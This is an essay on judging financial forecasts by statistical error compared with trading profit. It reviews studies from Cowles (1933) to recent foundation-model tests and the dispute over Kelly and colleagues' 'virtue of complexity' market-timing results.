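Cowles (1933), in *Can Stock Market Forecasters Forecast?*, judged 45 professional agencies by what a follower would have earned compared with the market, since advice to buy or sell has no squared error. Twenty fire insurance companies and 16 financial services had picked individual stocks, and 25 financial publications had predicted the whole market, with some agencies in both groups. Cowles answered the question in his title with "It is doubtful", as quoted in Bernstein's *Are Stock Prices Predictable?*. According to Indexology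 Blog's *Eighty One Years Later* (2013), he tabulated more than 7,500 recommendations and transactions, and concluded that the apparent skill of the best forecasters was most probably luck.

Dimanid and Veloce, in *Alfred Cowles and Robert Rhea on the Predictability of Stock Prices*, note that Cowles compared returns without adjusting for risk when he tested the Dow Theory, a well-known forecasting method. This flaw matters for later tests. In 1944 Cowles accepted that one forecaster's long record was too good to be chance.

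### Treasury bills

Leitch and Tanner (1991), in *Economic Forecast Evaluation*, asked why profit-maximising firms pay for professional forecasts when a naive model often does about as well by root mean squared error or average absolute error. They suggested that firms care about profit and that error measures are only weakly related to it.

They tested this on forecasts of the interest rate on Treasury bills, the American government's short-term debt. A bill's price rises when its interest rate falls, so a trader who expects lower rates buys. Dorfman and McIntosh (1997), in *Economic Criteria for Evaluating Commodity Price Forecasts*, use a rule they describe as similar to one of Leitch and Tanner's. It is the sign strategy with contracts in place of dollars. The trader buys one contract if the forecast is for a higher price, sells one short if it is for a lower price, and otherwise leaves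 the position alone.

Profits were significantly correlated with directional accuracy but not with root mean squared error, and larger errors often went with larger profits. Leitch and Tanner concluded that, if the results were robust, least-squares regression might be the wrong tool for many studies of economic behaviour.

In *Professional economic forecasts* (1995), Leitch and Tanner judged forecasts of gross national product by direction. Professional forecasts beat the cheaper alternatives on this measure, and directional accuracy had no systematic relationship with the error measures that earlier studies had used. But nobody can trade gross national product, so the paper relies on the interest-rate study for the link between direction and profit. Judging by direction also puts a no-change forecast at a disadvantage, because it has no direction, however small its errors.

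### The same pattern from worthless forecasts

Acar's (1993) thesis, *Economic Evaluation of Financial Forecasting*, supplies the missing benchmark for the results expected by chance. Acar worked out how error measures and profits are related when prices follow a random walk without drift, so that no forecast has any value. In that case, errors and profits have a very small negative correlation, and only directional accuracy has a strong linear relationship with profit.

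In the running example, suppose many forecasters issue random forecasts with a standard deviation of 2 basis points, each for a different stretch of returns. The correlation between a forecaster's hit rate and the profit of the sign strategy is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or 0.80. The correlation between MSE and the same profit is −0.02, because nearly all the variation in MSE comes from the volatility of the returns. Profit can therefore correlate strongly with hit rate and barely with MSE even when no forecaster has any skill.

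The comparison changes if everyone forecasts the same returns, since volatility then affects all the MSEs equally. With random forecasts of equal size, the correlation between MSE and sign profit would be −0.80, as strong as the correlation between hit rate and sign profit. It weakens again when some forecasters make larger forecasts than others. If the standard deviations of their forecasts are spread evenly from 5 to 25 basis points and the test covers five years of daily data, the correlation is −0.34. More data would weaken it further, because luck averages out and the squared-position term does not.

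The 1991 result is good evidence that MSE is a poor guide to a trader's profit, but weak evidence that directional accuracy measures skill. The hit rate and the sign strategy's profit depend on the same forecast signs, so they would be correlated even if the forecasts had no skill. Acar also found that tests based on the share of correct forecasts have very little power when returns have only weak positive autocorrelation.

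Even when the hit rate correlates highly with profit, the same hit rate can be worth different amounts of money in different markets. Dorfman and McIntosh simulated forecasters with a chosen hit rate on 1988 futures prices, spreading the correct calls at random over 250 trading days. After costs, a forecaster who was right 55 percent of the time was worth about −$1,700 a year in corn and +$6,400 in soybeans to a nearly risk-neutral trader who held a single contract in each case.

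### Choosing a forecaster for hog prices

Dorfman and McIntosh also asked whether a trader who picks forecasters by profit does better afterwards than one who picks by error. This avoids much of the circularity, because the forecasters are scored on earlier data than the trader's profit is measured on. They used quarterly forecasts of hog prices from an economic model, a time-series model and two experts at the University of Missouri. In each of 64 quarters from 1977 to 1992, the trader followed whichever source had scored best over the previous four quarters and traded one contract.

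Choosing by MSE earned an average of 341 dollars a quarter after costs, and choosing by past profit earned 669. Choosing by the certainty equivalent, which is average profit minus a penalty for risk, earned between 669 and 911, depending on how much the trader disliked risk. Dorfman and McIntosh conclude that MSE is far inferior.

The paper's figures don't settle the question. Quarterly profits had a standard deviation of 2,000 to 2,200 dollars, so each average has a standard error of about 260. The gap of 328 dollars between choosing by profit and choosing by MSE would reach two standard errors only if the two sets of profits had a correlation of at least about 0.8. That is possible, since both methods must often have picked the same source, but the paper doesn't report the correlation. An MSE computed from four forecasts is also very noisy. The best figure, 911 dollars, is biased upward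 because it was selected from the results for eight levels of risk aversion.

### Models of the stock market's return

*Do return prediction models add economic value?* (Cenesizoglu and Timmermann, 2012) is probably the largest comparison on stock market data before the recent machine-learning studies. It covers a large set of models in which both the average return and the volatility change over time. The benchmark was a constant equity premium, meaning the same expected return over safe assets in every period. Models very commonly had a higher out-of-sample MSE than the benchmark and yet added value when an investor used them to choose a portfolio.

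Luck could produce many such cases. In the running example, a worthless daily forecast with a standard deviation of 6 basis points, tested for ten years, has a 93 percent chance of a higher MSE than a forecast of zero, but an even chance of making money under the proportional strategy. The probability of both is 43 percent. For the ideal forecast multiplied by three, which is informative and has the same standard deviation, the probability is 53 percent. A higher MSE combined with a profit is therefore only weak evidence that a forecast is useful.

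Cenesizoglu and Timmermann also found that models with better statistical performance generally had more economic value, but the relationship explained only a small part of the differences in value. Noise must be part of the reason the relationship looks so weak. If independent noise made up half of the variation in each score, even a perfect underlying relationship would produce a correlation of only 0.5, and one score would explain only a quarter of the variation in the other.

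Error measures and profits can also genuinely disagree because these models forecast volatility too. An investor can gain by holding less in turbulent periods even if the forecast of the average return is worse than a constant, and the MSE of the return forecast doesn't measure that gain.

### Errors that matter more in a portfolio

When forecasts cover several assets, equal squared errors can reduce a portfolio's performance by very different amounts. In a later paper in the *Journal of Forecasting*, Salcher, Stöckl and Hanke derive a risk-adjusted error measure for several assets at once, of which ordinary root mean squared error is a special case under quite restrictive assumptions. They report that measures based on MSE often have a weak or even negative correlation with the Sharpe ratios of the resulting portfolios. Using simulations with normal, independent returns as well as real data,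 they then measure how much each simplifying assumption reduces the error measure's ability to explain the shortfall from the best attainable Sharpe ratio.

The textbook mean-variance problem shows which assumptions are likely to matter. Let $e$ be the list of errors in the expected returns, $\Sigma$ the matrix of variances and covariances of the returns, and $\gamma$ risk aversion. Compared with an investor who knows the true expected returns, one who relies on the forecasts loses utility of

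$$\frac{1}{2\gamma}\,e^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}e$$

If all assets are uncorrelated and equally volatile, this is the sum of squared errors times a constant. Otherwise it depends on the pattern of the errors as well as their size.

Suppose two assets each have a daily standard deviation of 1 percent and a correlation of 0.9, and that each forecast is off by 2 basis points. If both errors are in the same direction, an investor with a risk aversion of 1 loses about 2 basis points a day. If one forecast is too high and the other too low, the loss is 40 basis points a day, because the errors lead the investor to take a very large position in what looks like a nearly riskless trade, buying one asset and selling the other. MSE is the same in both cases, so a model with a lower MSE can easily produce the worse portfolio.

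In the industry-portfolio test in *Lost in Translation*, better forecasts eventually lowered the Sharpe ratio. With 30 portfolios, Salcher and colleagues found that the monthly ratio peaked at 0.087 when the forecasts contained 2 percent of the actual future return, and fell to 0.046 at 10 percent. The average return rose from 1.5 to 25 percent a month, but the standard deviation rose from 142 to 805 percent.

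Those standard deviations suggest a fault in how the optimiser scales positions. It divides every position by the sum of all positions so that they add up to one. When long and short positions nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the scaled positions become very large. When the sum is negative, the division turns long positions into short ones and short positions into long ones. Mixing in future returns spreads the forecasts further apart without changing their average much, so both problems presumably become more common as accuracy improves. A few extreme months can then dominate the results, and the exact share of future returns at which the Sharpe ratio peaks is probably due to chance.

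### Pretrained models on American stocks

Recent tests of machine-learning models are large enough to separate real disagreement between error measures and profits from noise. *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance* (Rahimikia, Ni and Wang, 2025) tests models that developers train on huge collections of unrelated time series and then apply to new ones. It tests two of them, Amazon's Chronos and Google's TimesFM, as released, after further training on stock returns (fine-tuning), and when trained from scratch on stock returns. The benchmark is CatBoost, which combines many decision trees.

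Each model forecast the next day's return for American stocks from 2001 to 2023. Every day, the simulated trader bought the tenth of stocks with the highest forecasts and sold short the tenth with the lowest, and paid no trading costs. The table gives the results for models that received the previous 512 days of returns. R² is measured against a forecast of zero. Equal-weighted portfolios invest the same amount in each stock, and value-weighted ones invest more in larger companies.

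| Model | R² (%) | Hit rate (%) | Sharpe ratio, equal-weighted | Sharpe ratio, value-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | −0.03 | 51.16 | 6.39 | 0.32 |
| Chronos, from scratch | −0.59 | 51.36 | 5.42 | 1.04 |
| Chronos, as released | −1.37 | 51.01 | 2.92 | 0.29 |
| Chronos, fine-tuned | −1.89 | 50.27 | −0.32 | −0.18 |
| TimesFM, as released | −2.80 | 49.82 | −0.18 | −0.25 |
| TimesFM, from scratch | −14.75 | 51.12 | 3.61 | 0.51 |
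| TimesFM, fine-tuned | −146.79 | 49.97 | −0.73 | −0.07 |

R² and the equal-weighted Sharpe ratio broadly agree, with a rank correlation of 0.75 across the seven rows. For value-weighted portfolios it is only 0.39. The hit rate does better, at 0.86 and 0.93. With seven models, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level, so only the hit rate passes. (The seven rows are a selection from many more configurations, which makes these figures rough.)

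Comparisons between individual models are more informative. Over 23 years, the standard error of a yearly Sharpe ratio is about 0.2, and that of the difference between two is about 0.3 if their profits are unrelated. TimesFM trained from scratch has a far worse R² than Chronos as released, but its Sharpe ratio is 0.69 higher, a difference of more than two standard errors. When Rahimikia and colleagues trained the same TimesFM on returns from 94 countries and regions together with company characteristics, its Sharpe ratio rose to 7.62. This is about four standard errors above CatBoost's Sharpe ratio, although TimesFM's R² of about −1.3 percent is still clearly lower than CatBoost's.

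With 252 days of past returns, fine-tuning improved the R² of Chronos from −2.49 to −1.85 percent, but the Sharpe ratio fell from 1.30 to 0.07. Fine-tuning reduced the forecasts' average error but made them worse at picking out the stocks at the two extremes, the only ones the portfolio holds.

Another pretrained model, Toto, had the most extreme result. Its R² was −110.78 percent, which means its squared errors were more than twice those of a forecast of zero. Yet its equal-weighted Sharpe ratio was 6.10, statistically indistinguishable from CatBoost's. Part of that performance may come from look-ahead, which the models trained from scratch avoid.

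All these Sharpe ratios depend on daily trading in many small stocks. CatBoost's falls from 6.39 to 0.32 when the portfolio holds more of the larger companies. At trading costs of 40 basis points, every model in the paper's cost tables has a negative ratio. Rankings by two different profit measures can therefore differ about as much as rankings by profit and by squared error. For example, Chronos trained from scratch ranks above CatBoost under value weighting but below it under equal weighting.

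### Index futures

Upadhyay (2026), in *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, found little skill whether forecasts were scored by error or by profit. Five pretrained models forecast returns on Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 futures 5 to 120 minutes ahead. Upadhyay fixed the analysis plan in advance and opened the main test data once. None of the 160 combinations of model, input, horizon and market had a lower average absolute error than a forecast of no change.

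Upadhyay also simulated trading on the sign of every forecast. Before costs, the profit was significantly above zero in 7 of the 160 combinations, and chance alone would produce four to eight, depending on how strict the test is. The two scores therefore agree, since neither shows evidence of predictive skill. In an earlier check on development data, rescaling every forecast to its best size brought the errors to within half a percent of those of the no-change forecast, so most of the excess error had come from forecasts that were too large.

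One daily signal did seem to do well on correlation but poorly on profit. The forecasts of Kronos, a model pretrained on financial price records, had a significant rank correlation of 0.116 with the next day's Nasdaq return over 349 days (p = 0.015). Trading on their sign earned 4,682 dollars after costs. Always buying earned 13,587 dollars, and the best 5 percent of random strategies earned more than 16,219 dollars, so Upadhyay counted the signal as a failure.

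This trading test was very demanding. The threshold of 16,219 dollars implies that a random strategy's profit has a standard deviation of about 10,000 dollars. A sign strategy based on a true correlation of 0.116 would earn about 17,000 dollars on average, so it would pass only about half the time. The failure is therefore weaker evidence against the signal than the later data, in which the correlation for the Nasdaq dropped to −0.008. The signal passed both tests for the S&P 500 in that later period, but this was one of four results that Upadhyay examined, and the paper doesn't claim it as a finding.

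Upadhyay also found that one kind of correlation gives worthless forecasts a high score. Some evaluations rank the forecasts made at different times of one day, correlate them with the returns that followed, and average the correlations over days. On this measure, Kronos scored 0.188 for returns 30 minutes ahead, although its errors were 1.72 times those of a no-change forecast. A simple rule that always predicts the price will move back to its recent average scored 0.348.

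The rule does well because the calculation subtracts each day's average. That average includes later prices, so a price below it tends to come before a rise, even in a random walk. If the forecast is minus the current price and there are $n$ forecasts a day, the expected covariance within the day is $\sigma^2(n-1)/2n$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one step. No trader could earn this, because nobody knows the day's average until the day is over. When Upadhyay gave every one-minute return a random sign, which removes any real predictability of direction, the rule still scored 0.331.

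## Can a model with a negative R² make money?

Kelly and colleagues, whose formula for the expected MSE appeared earlier, give the best-known example of profitable forecasts with a poor R². They tried to time the American stock market with a large family of models, most of which had a negative R². They concluded that out-of-sample R² is generally a poor measure of economic value and that researchers should judge forecasts by results such as the Sharpe ratio. At least six papers had challenged their findings by August 2025, according to Lee's Bloomberg report *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (2025). Much of the dispute is about whether the models learned anything from their data, which the profit alone can't settle.

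### The experiment

The models forecast the monthly return of a broad index of American shares from 1926 to 2020. Their 15 predictors were the market's return in the previous month and 14 variables from earlier research by Goyal and Welch, including the dividend yield, inflation and the interest rate on Treasury bills. Kelly and colleagues divided each return by the market's volatility over the previous 12 months.

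A linear regression on 15 predictors has only 15 slopes to estimate. To build much larger models from the same information, Kelly and colleagues used random Fourier features, which are waves of the form

$$S_{i,t} = \sin(\gamma\,\omega_i^{\top}G_t)\quad\text{or}\quad\cos(\gamma\,\omega_i^{\top}G_t)$$

Here $G_t$ is the list of predictors, $\omega_i$ is a list of random weights, and $\gamma$, set to 2, controls how sharply the waves bend. A weighted sum of many such waves can approximate almost any smooth function of the predictors.

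1. Create between 2 and 12,000 features.
2. Take the last 12 months of data (or 60, or 120) and regress the returns on the features. Use ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, with penalties from almost nothing to very strong, and leave out the intercept.
3. Forecast next month's return and hold a position in the market equal to the forecast.
4. Move forward one month and repeat to the end of the data.
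5. Do all of this with 1,000 different sets of random weights, and average the performance figures.

The table compares three models trained on 12 months of data. The information ratio here is the Sharpe ratio of the profit left after a regression removes the strategy's exposure to the market.

| Model | R² | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Information ratio against the market | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
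| 15 predictors, almost no penalty | −9,764% | −0.11 | −0.16 | −1.6 |
| 15 predictors, strong penalty | −3.8% | 0.46 | 0.33 | 3.1 |
| 12,000 features, strong penalty | +0.6% | 0.47 | 0.31 | 2.9 |

The paper's introduction describes 0.47 as the improvement over holding the market, but the results give it as the strategy's own Sharpe ratio. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction* gives the market's ratio over almost the same period as 0.51, so the strategy alone did slightly worse than the index. But it made money at times when the index did badly. Combining the two in the best proportions would have given an investor a ratio of about $\sqrt{0.51^2+0.31^2}$, or 0.60.

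The largest model, with its strong penalty, also has a positive R². A model with a negative R² can certainly make money, and the clearest case in the table is the linear model with the strong penalty. From the two figures, I estimate that its forecasts were nearly three times too large, and that shrinking them would have given an R² of nearly 2 percent against a forecast of zero.

### Why more parameters can help

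Kelly and colleagues argue that when nobody knows the true relationship between predictors and returns, a small model approximates it badly. In that case, they argue, the usual advice to keep models small, especially with so few data, is wrong.

Their theory depends on the ratio of features to months of data. When the two are about equal, the regression has just enough coefficients to fit the training data exactly, the coefficients become very large, and out-of-sample R² falls without limit. When there are many more features than months, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Ridge regression with a vanishing penalty, which they call "ridgeless", picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

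A toy case shows why this makes the forecasts calmer. Suppose the training data are a single month with a return of $r$, and each of $P$ features is either +1 or −1. The smallest coefficients that reproduce $r$ have a size of $r/P$ each. The forecast for a new month is then

$$r \times (\text{share of features with the same sign} - \text{share with the opposite sign})$$

With one feature, the forecast is always $r$ or $-r$. With thousands of unrelated features, about half have the same sign as before, so the forecast is close to zero.

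In the theory, the timing strategy's average profit rises with the number of features because the approximation improves. Once there are more features than months, the volatility of profit also falls, so the Sharpe ratio rises. R² can remain negative throughout. Larger models lose their advantage if the small model is correct, but Kelly and colleagues consider this unrealistic. In *The Virtue of Complexity*, a talk on the work, Kelly (2025) recommends using "the largest P you can compute", where P is the number of features.

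The theory assumes that the predictors contain information about returns. If they contain none, the average profit from timing is zero, however large the model is. The theory therefore explains how a large model could profit from a real relationship, but we need separate evidence that the historical profits came from one.

### A weighted average of recent returns

In the toy case, the forecast is a past return multiplied by a measure of how similar the two months are. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, shows that the same holds for any ridgeless regression with more features than observations. With 12 months of training data, the forecast is

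$$f_{t+1} = \sum_{k=0}^{11} w_{k,t}\,r_{t-k}$$

where the weights $w_{k,t}$ are larger for months whose features resemble the current ones. With thousands of Fourier features, the similarity between two months is almost exactly

$$\exp\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{2}d^2\right)$$

where $d$ is the distance between the 15 original predictors in the two months. With $\gamma = 2$, the similarity is 0.92 at a distance of 0.2, 0.61 at 0.5 and 0.14 at 1. (Kelly and colleagues also rescale the features within each window, which changes the weights slightly.) The 12,000 features are therefore a roundabout way of calculating distances between 15 numbers.

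With decades of data, this method would be sensible. It would find past months that resembled the present and average the returns that followed, much as *OFTER* does with days. But most of the 15 predictors change slowly. Within a 12-month window, the month whose dividend yield is closest to today's is usually the last one, so the most recent returns get the largest weights and the method becomes a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, the distances between months grow and all the weights shrink, so the strategy also takes smaller positions.

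Nagel tested this explanation with a rule that needs no regression at all:

$$\text{position}_t = \frac{0.05}{\hat\sigma^2_{x}}\sum_{k=0}^{11}\frac{12-k}{78}\,r_{t-k}$$

Here $\hat\sigma^2_x$ is the average variance of the 15 predictors over the last 12 months. The latest return gets a weight of 12/78, or 15 percent, and the oldest gets 1 percent.

The simple rule had an information ratio against the market of 0.39 (t = 3.7). In the same test, the ridgeless model with 12,000 features had a ratio of 0.26 (t = 2.4). Nagel did not divide returns by volatility in this test, to avoid a small bias. When Nagel also removed the ridgeless model's exposure to the simple rule, its ratio dropped to 0.10 (t = 0.9).

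That last figure has a standard error of about 0.11, so it alone doesn't prove that the complex model adds nothing. A true ratio of 0.3 would be just within the 95 percent interval. The algebra, together with a comparison to a version that calculates the similarities directly from the 15 predictors, is stronger evidence. Once Nagel removed the exposure to that version, the complex model's ratio was −0.01.

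The explanation also accounts for why the complex strategy cut its position before 14 of the 15 recessions in the sample. Kelly and colleagues describe the strategy as having learned to do this. According to Nagel, it cut positions because the predictors became more volatile, and the simple rule tends to do the same. Almost all the gains of both strategies came before the 1970s.

Kelly and colleagues had found that their model earned significantly more than a standard 12-month momentum strategy could explain, and that it relied most on the three fastest-moving predictors. But the standard strategy doesn't scale its positions by the volatility of the predictors.

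### Returns that reverse, predictors with scrambled signs

If the model had learned from its training data that momentum is profitable, it should stop following momentum when momentum stops being profitable. Nagel therefore added artificial noise to the market's returns, designed so that low returns tend to follow a high return over the next two months. Assuming the market's own monthly volatility is about 5 percent, the altered returns have a correlation of about −0.12 with the previous month's return and about −0.15 with the return two months earlier.

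The complex model kept following momentum and lost money. Its information ratio was −0.19 (t = −1.8), and the simple rule's was −0.43 (t = −4.1). Nagel argues that a model that had merely failed to learn would have earned about nothing, whereas this one consistently bet in the wrong direction.

The test is a little unfair, because no method could detect a correlation of −0.12 from 12 observations, where the standard error is about 0.3. But 12 months could not have revealed the real momentum either, which must have been weaker still, since Nagel made the artificial reversals strong enough to outweigh it. The model must therefore have favored momentum before it was fitted to any returns.

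Nagel's other test altered the predictors instead of the returns. For each predictor, Nagel estimated how much of its value carries over from month to month, then kept the size of each monthly surprise but randomized its sign. The altered predictors are as persistent as the real ones and are volatile at the same times, but most of the information in their direction is gone. Even so, the complex model's information ratio was 0.23 (t = 2.2), about nine tenths of the 0.26 it had with the real predictors.

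Kelly and Malamud (2025) replied to the critics in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*. 양 (2025) summarises their answers in *Virtue of Complexity*, seminar slides in Korean from Seoul National University. On the reversal test, Kelly and Malamud say that a model will naturally miss the pattern if someone changes only the returns it has to predict. They also ran their own scrambling test, using artificial predictors that were as persistent and as correlated with one another as the real ones but unrelated to returns. The forecasting ability disappeared.

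The two scrambling tests treat volatility differently. Nagel says that Kelly and Malamud drew their artificial surprises from a distribution with constant volatility, which removes the volatility timing as well as the information. Together, the tests suggest that the profit depends on when the predictors are volatile and hardly at all on which way they move. The volatility of economic data may well be useful for timing the market, but the strategy uses it because of how the features work, regardless of the returns in the training window. Nagel told Bloomberg that "this mechanical thing happened to work well by luck".

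### How much can twelve months teach?

Nagel also calculated the highest Sharpe ratio that learning could have produced. Twelve observations provide information about only 12 of the 12,000 independent directions in which the coefficients might point. If all the features matter equally and are uncorrelated, a model with the same signal strength as in the theory of Kelly and colleagues would have an annual Sharpe ratio of only 0.017. Without any noise in returns, it would still be only about 0.10. With 1,200 features, the figures are 0.06 and 0.30, so the observed performance would require perfectly predictable returns.

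The weak point of this calculation is its assumption about the features, because waves built from 15 slow-moving predictors are highly correlated and the true relationship might involve far fewer than 12,000 directions. Even a much simpler relationship would hardly help the trader. Suppose a single known predictor explains 1 percent of the variation in monthly returns, a strong signal by the standards of this field. A trader who knew its slope would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.35. If the trader had to estimate the slope from the last 12 months, the formula of Jacquier and colleagues for the out-of-sample ratio gives about 0.10. Fallahgoul (2025) reaches a similar conclusion using limits from information theory on how much can be learned from samples of this size.

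If the profit came from learning, it should grow with more training data. In market timing, the complex model's Sharpe ratio instead fell from 0.47 with 12 months of data to 0.42 with 60 and 0.41 with 120. Didisheim, Ke, Kelly and Malamud applied random features to individual stocks, where each month provides thousands of returns instead of one, and got higher Sharpe ratios with 360 months than with 12. Nagel accepts this as a sign that the larger model captures real patterns in individual stock returns.

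Kelly and Malamud don't deny that small samples limit learning. With Chen, they turned the point into an argument that returns are more predictable than they look. In *Limits To (Machine) Learning* (2025), they derive a lower bound on the R² that a forecaster with unlimited data could reach. Bryzgalova (2026), discussing the paper at a conference in Singapore, gives the bound as

$$R^2_{*} \ge \frac{R^2 + L}{1 + L}$$

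where $R^2$ is the out-of-sample figure and $L$ is the loss that the method suffers from fitting noise. In the running example, a regression on one year of daily data has an expected R² of −0.0036 and loses about 0.0040 to estimation. The formula turns these into 0.0004, which is the true value.

The idea resembles the Clark–West adjustment, but noise makes it hard to use. Over ten years of testing, the measured R² in this example would typically differ from its expected value by about 0.0026, six times the size of the signal. Even a reliable bound would show only that there is something to learn, and the dispute over the market-timing profits is about whether these models had learned it.

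### Averages of a thousand strategies

Other critics objected to how Kelly and colleagues calculated their results. Berk (2023) pointed out that the reported Sharpe ratios are averages over 1,000 sets of random weights, and that no investor can earn an average of ratios. But an investor could hold the average of the 1,000 positions, and that portfolio would usually have a higher Sharpe ratio than the reported average, because some of the randomness cancels out.

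Averaging the positions matters most for small models, whose results depend heavily on which random features they draw. Buncic (2025) averaged the forecasts before measuring performance and put the intercept back. The advantage of large models then disappeared, and simple models reached higher Sharpe ratios.

Kelly and Malamud answer that an average of many small models is really a large one. They are right, since 1,000 models with two random features each have 2,000 features in total. The number of features in a single model is therefore a poor measure of complexity, and in their reply they now distinguish "nominal" from "effective" complexity. They add that Buncic's simple models have much lower information ratios despite their high Sharpe ratios. A model that mostly holds the market would show that combination. Nagel reports that the choice of averaging method has little effect for the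 models with 12,000 features.

They defend leaving out the intercept by arguing that a model with one largely turns into a momentum strategy. The critics would agree with that, but they deny that leaving out the intercept prevents the problem.

Cartea, Jin and Shi (2025) considered errors in the predictors. In their theory, and in experiments that added noise to the real predictors, the Sharpe ratio falls as complexity rises once the errors are large enough. Kelly and Malamud reply that this is a special case of the original theory, that enough noise will ruin any model, and that the pattern is the opposite in the unaltered data. Their reply seems fair for the original results, since the real predictors presumably already contain some measurement error and performance still rose with complexity.

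They conclude that the challenges "have little bearing on the theoretical arguments or empirical findings" of the original paper. Kelly also cites later work that found Sharpe ratios rising with complexity in international stocks, bonds, commodities, currencies and interest rates. This makes it less likely that the original result was a fluke in one American index, but it doesn't show which of the two explanations is right. Following trends has been profitable in many of these markets, so a method that produces momentum automatically would have done well in them too.

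### The average of the last twelve months

Kelly and Malamud object to Nagel's momentum rule because a rule designed after studying a model's behaviour will naturally resemble the model. *(Mis)Understanding Benign Overfitting in Equity Return Prediction*, by Guo, Huang, Li and Yu, avoids this objection by comparing the model with the oldest forecast in the field, the average return over the training window.

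They prove that if the features contain no information, the best ridge penalty is infinite. An infinite penalty removes every feature and leaves only the intercept, which is the historical average. They re-estimated the models with an intercept, over 1931 to 2020 and with 12 months of training data. Trading on the average alone had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43. The ridgeless model with 12,000 features had 0.45, as did the one with the strong penalty. Neither earned significantly more than the market and the historical average together could explain (t = 1.5 and 1.2). Measured against the average, both had an R² of about zero or slightly below.

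When Guo and colleagues chose the penalty by testing each candidate on the latest month of the window, they selected the largest one available in 48 percent of months. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that forecasts with a large penalty had a correlation of 97.5 percent with the average of the past 12 months.

The original models had no intercept, so they could not have fallen back on the average in this way. Guo and colleagues argue that they did so through slow-moving features instead. Over 12 months, such a feature is nearly constant, so its coefficient acts as an intercept. To prevent this, Guo and colleagues subtracted each feature's average over the training window before running the regression. The table shows the results for 12,000 features, with t-statistics for profit beyond what exposure to the market explains.

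| Penalty | Sharpe ratio, original features | t-statistic | Sharpe ratio, centred features | t-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ridgeless) | 0.40 | 3.0 | 0.18 | 1.7 |
| Strong | 0.46 | 3.0 | 0.12 | 1.2 |
| Chosen from the data | 0.35 | 2.1 | 0.13 | 1.0 |

Centring the features leaves only the timing that comes from movements in the predictors within the window, and this timing is not distinguishable from zero.

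The intercept matters here because the models predict returns divided by their volatility, which average 0.16 with a t-statistic of 5. Kelly and Malamud say the intercept can be left out because the average monthly return is only 0.7 percent, but that figure is for returns before they are divided by volatility.

But I don't think the 12-month average explains everything. The original model with the strong penalty has a correlation of only 0.50 with a strategy based on the average, and its t-statistic is still 1.8 after removing its exposure to that strategy. The volatility timing that Nagel identified may account for the rest. The 12-month average is itself a momentum rule, which had significant timing ability before 1975 and none afterwards. From 1975 to 2020, the strategy based on it had a Sharpe ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.56 for the market.

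### Separating profit from learning

Kelly and colleagues showed that a particular rule for taking positions would have made money. Further tests are needed to tell whether the profit came from what a model learned from its data, and each test used in this dispute can mislead if set up badly.

The simplest check is to compare the strategy with plain rules that take similar positions. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* examines nine strategies for timing the S&P 500 between 1987 and 2021. By the conventional test, all nine have Sharpe ratios significantly above zero, and six still do after an adjustment for the error in estimating the forecasts. None is significantly better than any of three passive benchmarks. The best comparison is with what the method would do if its inputs were useless. For a regression, that usually means forecasting the average of recent returns. The plain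 rule can be chosen after seeing the model, as Nagel's was, because the question is whether the model does anything more than the rule, not whether an investor could have chosen the rule in advance.

Scrambling the predictors directly tests whether the information in them matters. The scrambling has to preserve every property of the data that could produce profit mechanically, such as persistence and changes in volatility. Guo and colleagues did this by replacing the predictors with those from a block of consecutive months at a random point in the sample, while keeping the returns in place. The model had a Sharpe ratio of 0.43 with the real predictors and an average of 0.43 over 100 scrambled versions. Its R² was worse with the real predictors than in any of the scrambled versions. Guo and colleagues used models with an intercept, so this result doesn't cover the original specification, but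 Nagel's results with random signs do.

Artificial returns can be used to test whether a method changes its behaviour when the pattern in the data changes. The planted pattern has to be strong enough for a good method to find in the available data, or every method will fail the test. In the running example, Michael and colleagues used roughly 3,500 days to fit *OFTER*. With a correlation of 0.02, the expected t-statistic over that many days would be only 1.2, which is too weak for a fair test on one fund. With a correlation of 0.06, it would be about 3.6.

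The same controls would suit *OFTER*, since its method is similar. It has years of history to search, so it doesn't need to fall back on the last few returns as the 12-month models did. A researcher could replace its inputs with blocks from other periods and rerun the trading simulation. If the Sharpe ratio of 1.62 stayed about the same, the profit would have come from something other than the information in the inputs.

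## Should models be trained and chosen on profit?

Researchers who evaluate a model by its profit may also use profit to train it or to choose among models. OFTER chooses among its candidate forecasts by past profit, and some neural networks are trained only to maximize profit. Whether this is wise depends on which forecast would score best on profit and how much noise this criterion adds to the fitting.

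### The forecast with the best expected score

Suppose a forecaster expects tomorrow's return to be $m$ and may report any number $f$. Under the proportional strategy, the expected profit is $fm$. If $m$ is 2 basis points, reporting 4 instead of 2 doubles the expected profit, and reporting 400 multiplies it by 200. A larger forecast always raises the expected profit, so no forecast is best. Under the sign strategy, every positive forecast has the same expected profit of 2 basis points.

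A forecaster can get the highest hit rate by always predicting the more likely sign, but trading on that prediction may lose money. If an asset gains 0.1 percent on nine days out of ten and loses 2 percent on the tenth, a forecaster who always predicts a gain is right 90 percent of the time, but the asset falls by an average of 0.11 percent a day.

Multiplying every forecast by the same number leaves the Sharpe ratio unchanged, but the forecasts still have to be in the right proportion to one another. The ratio is highest when

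$$f_t \propto \frac{m_t}{\sigma_t^2 + m_t^2}$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of that day's return. For weak forecasts, $m_t^2$ is negligible. When volatility doubles, the forecaster should therefore cut the forecast to a quarter even if the expected return is the same. A model that maximises the Sharpe ratio produces positions, and nobody should read them as predicted returns.

With squared error, the expected score is

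$$\text{mean}\big((r-f)^2\big) = \sigma^2 + (m-f)^2$$

so the forecaster does best by reporting $m$ and worse by reporting anything else. Statisticians call a scoring rule consistent for the expected return if no forecast has a better expected score than the expected return itself, whatever the distribution. The rule is strictly consistent if every other forecast scores worse. Squared error is strictly consistent. Sign profit is consistent but not strictly so, and proportional profit is not consistent at all, because a forecast of $2m$ beats $m$.

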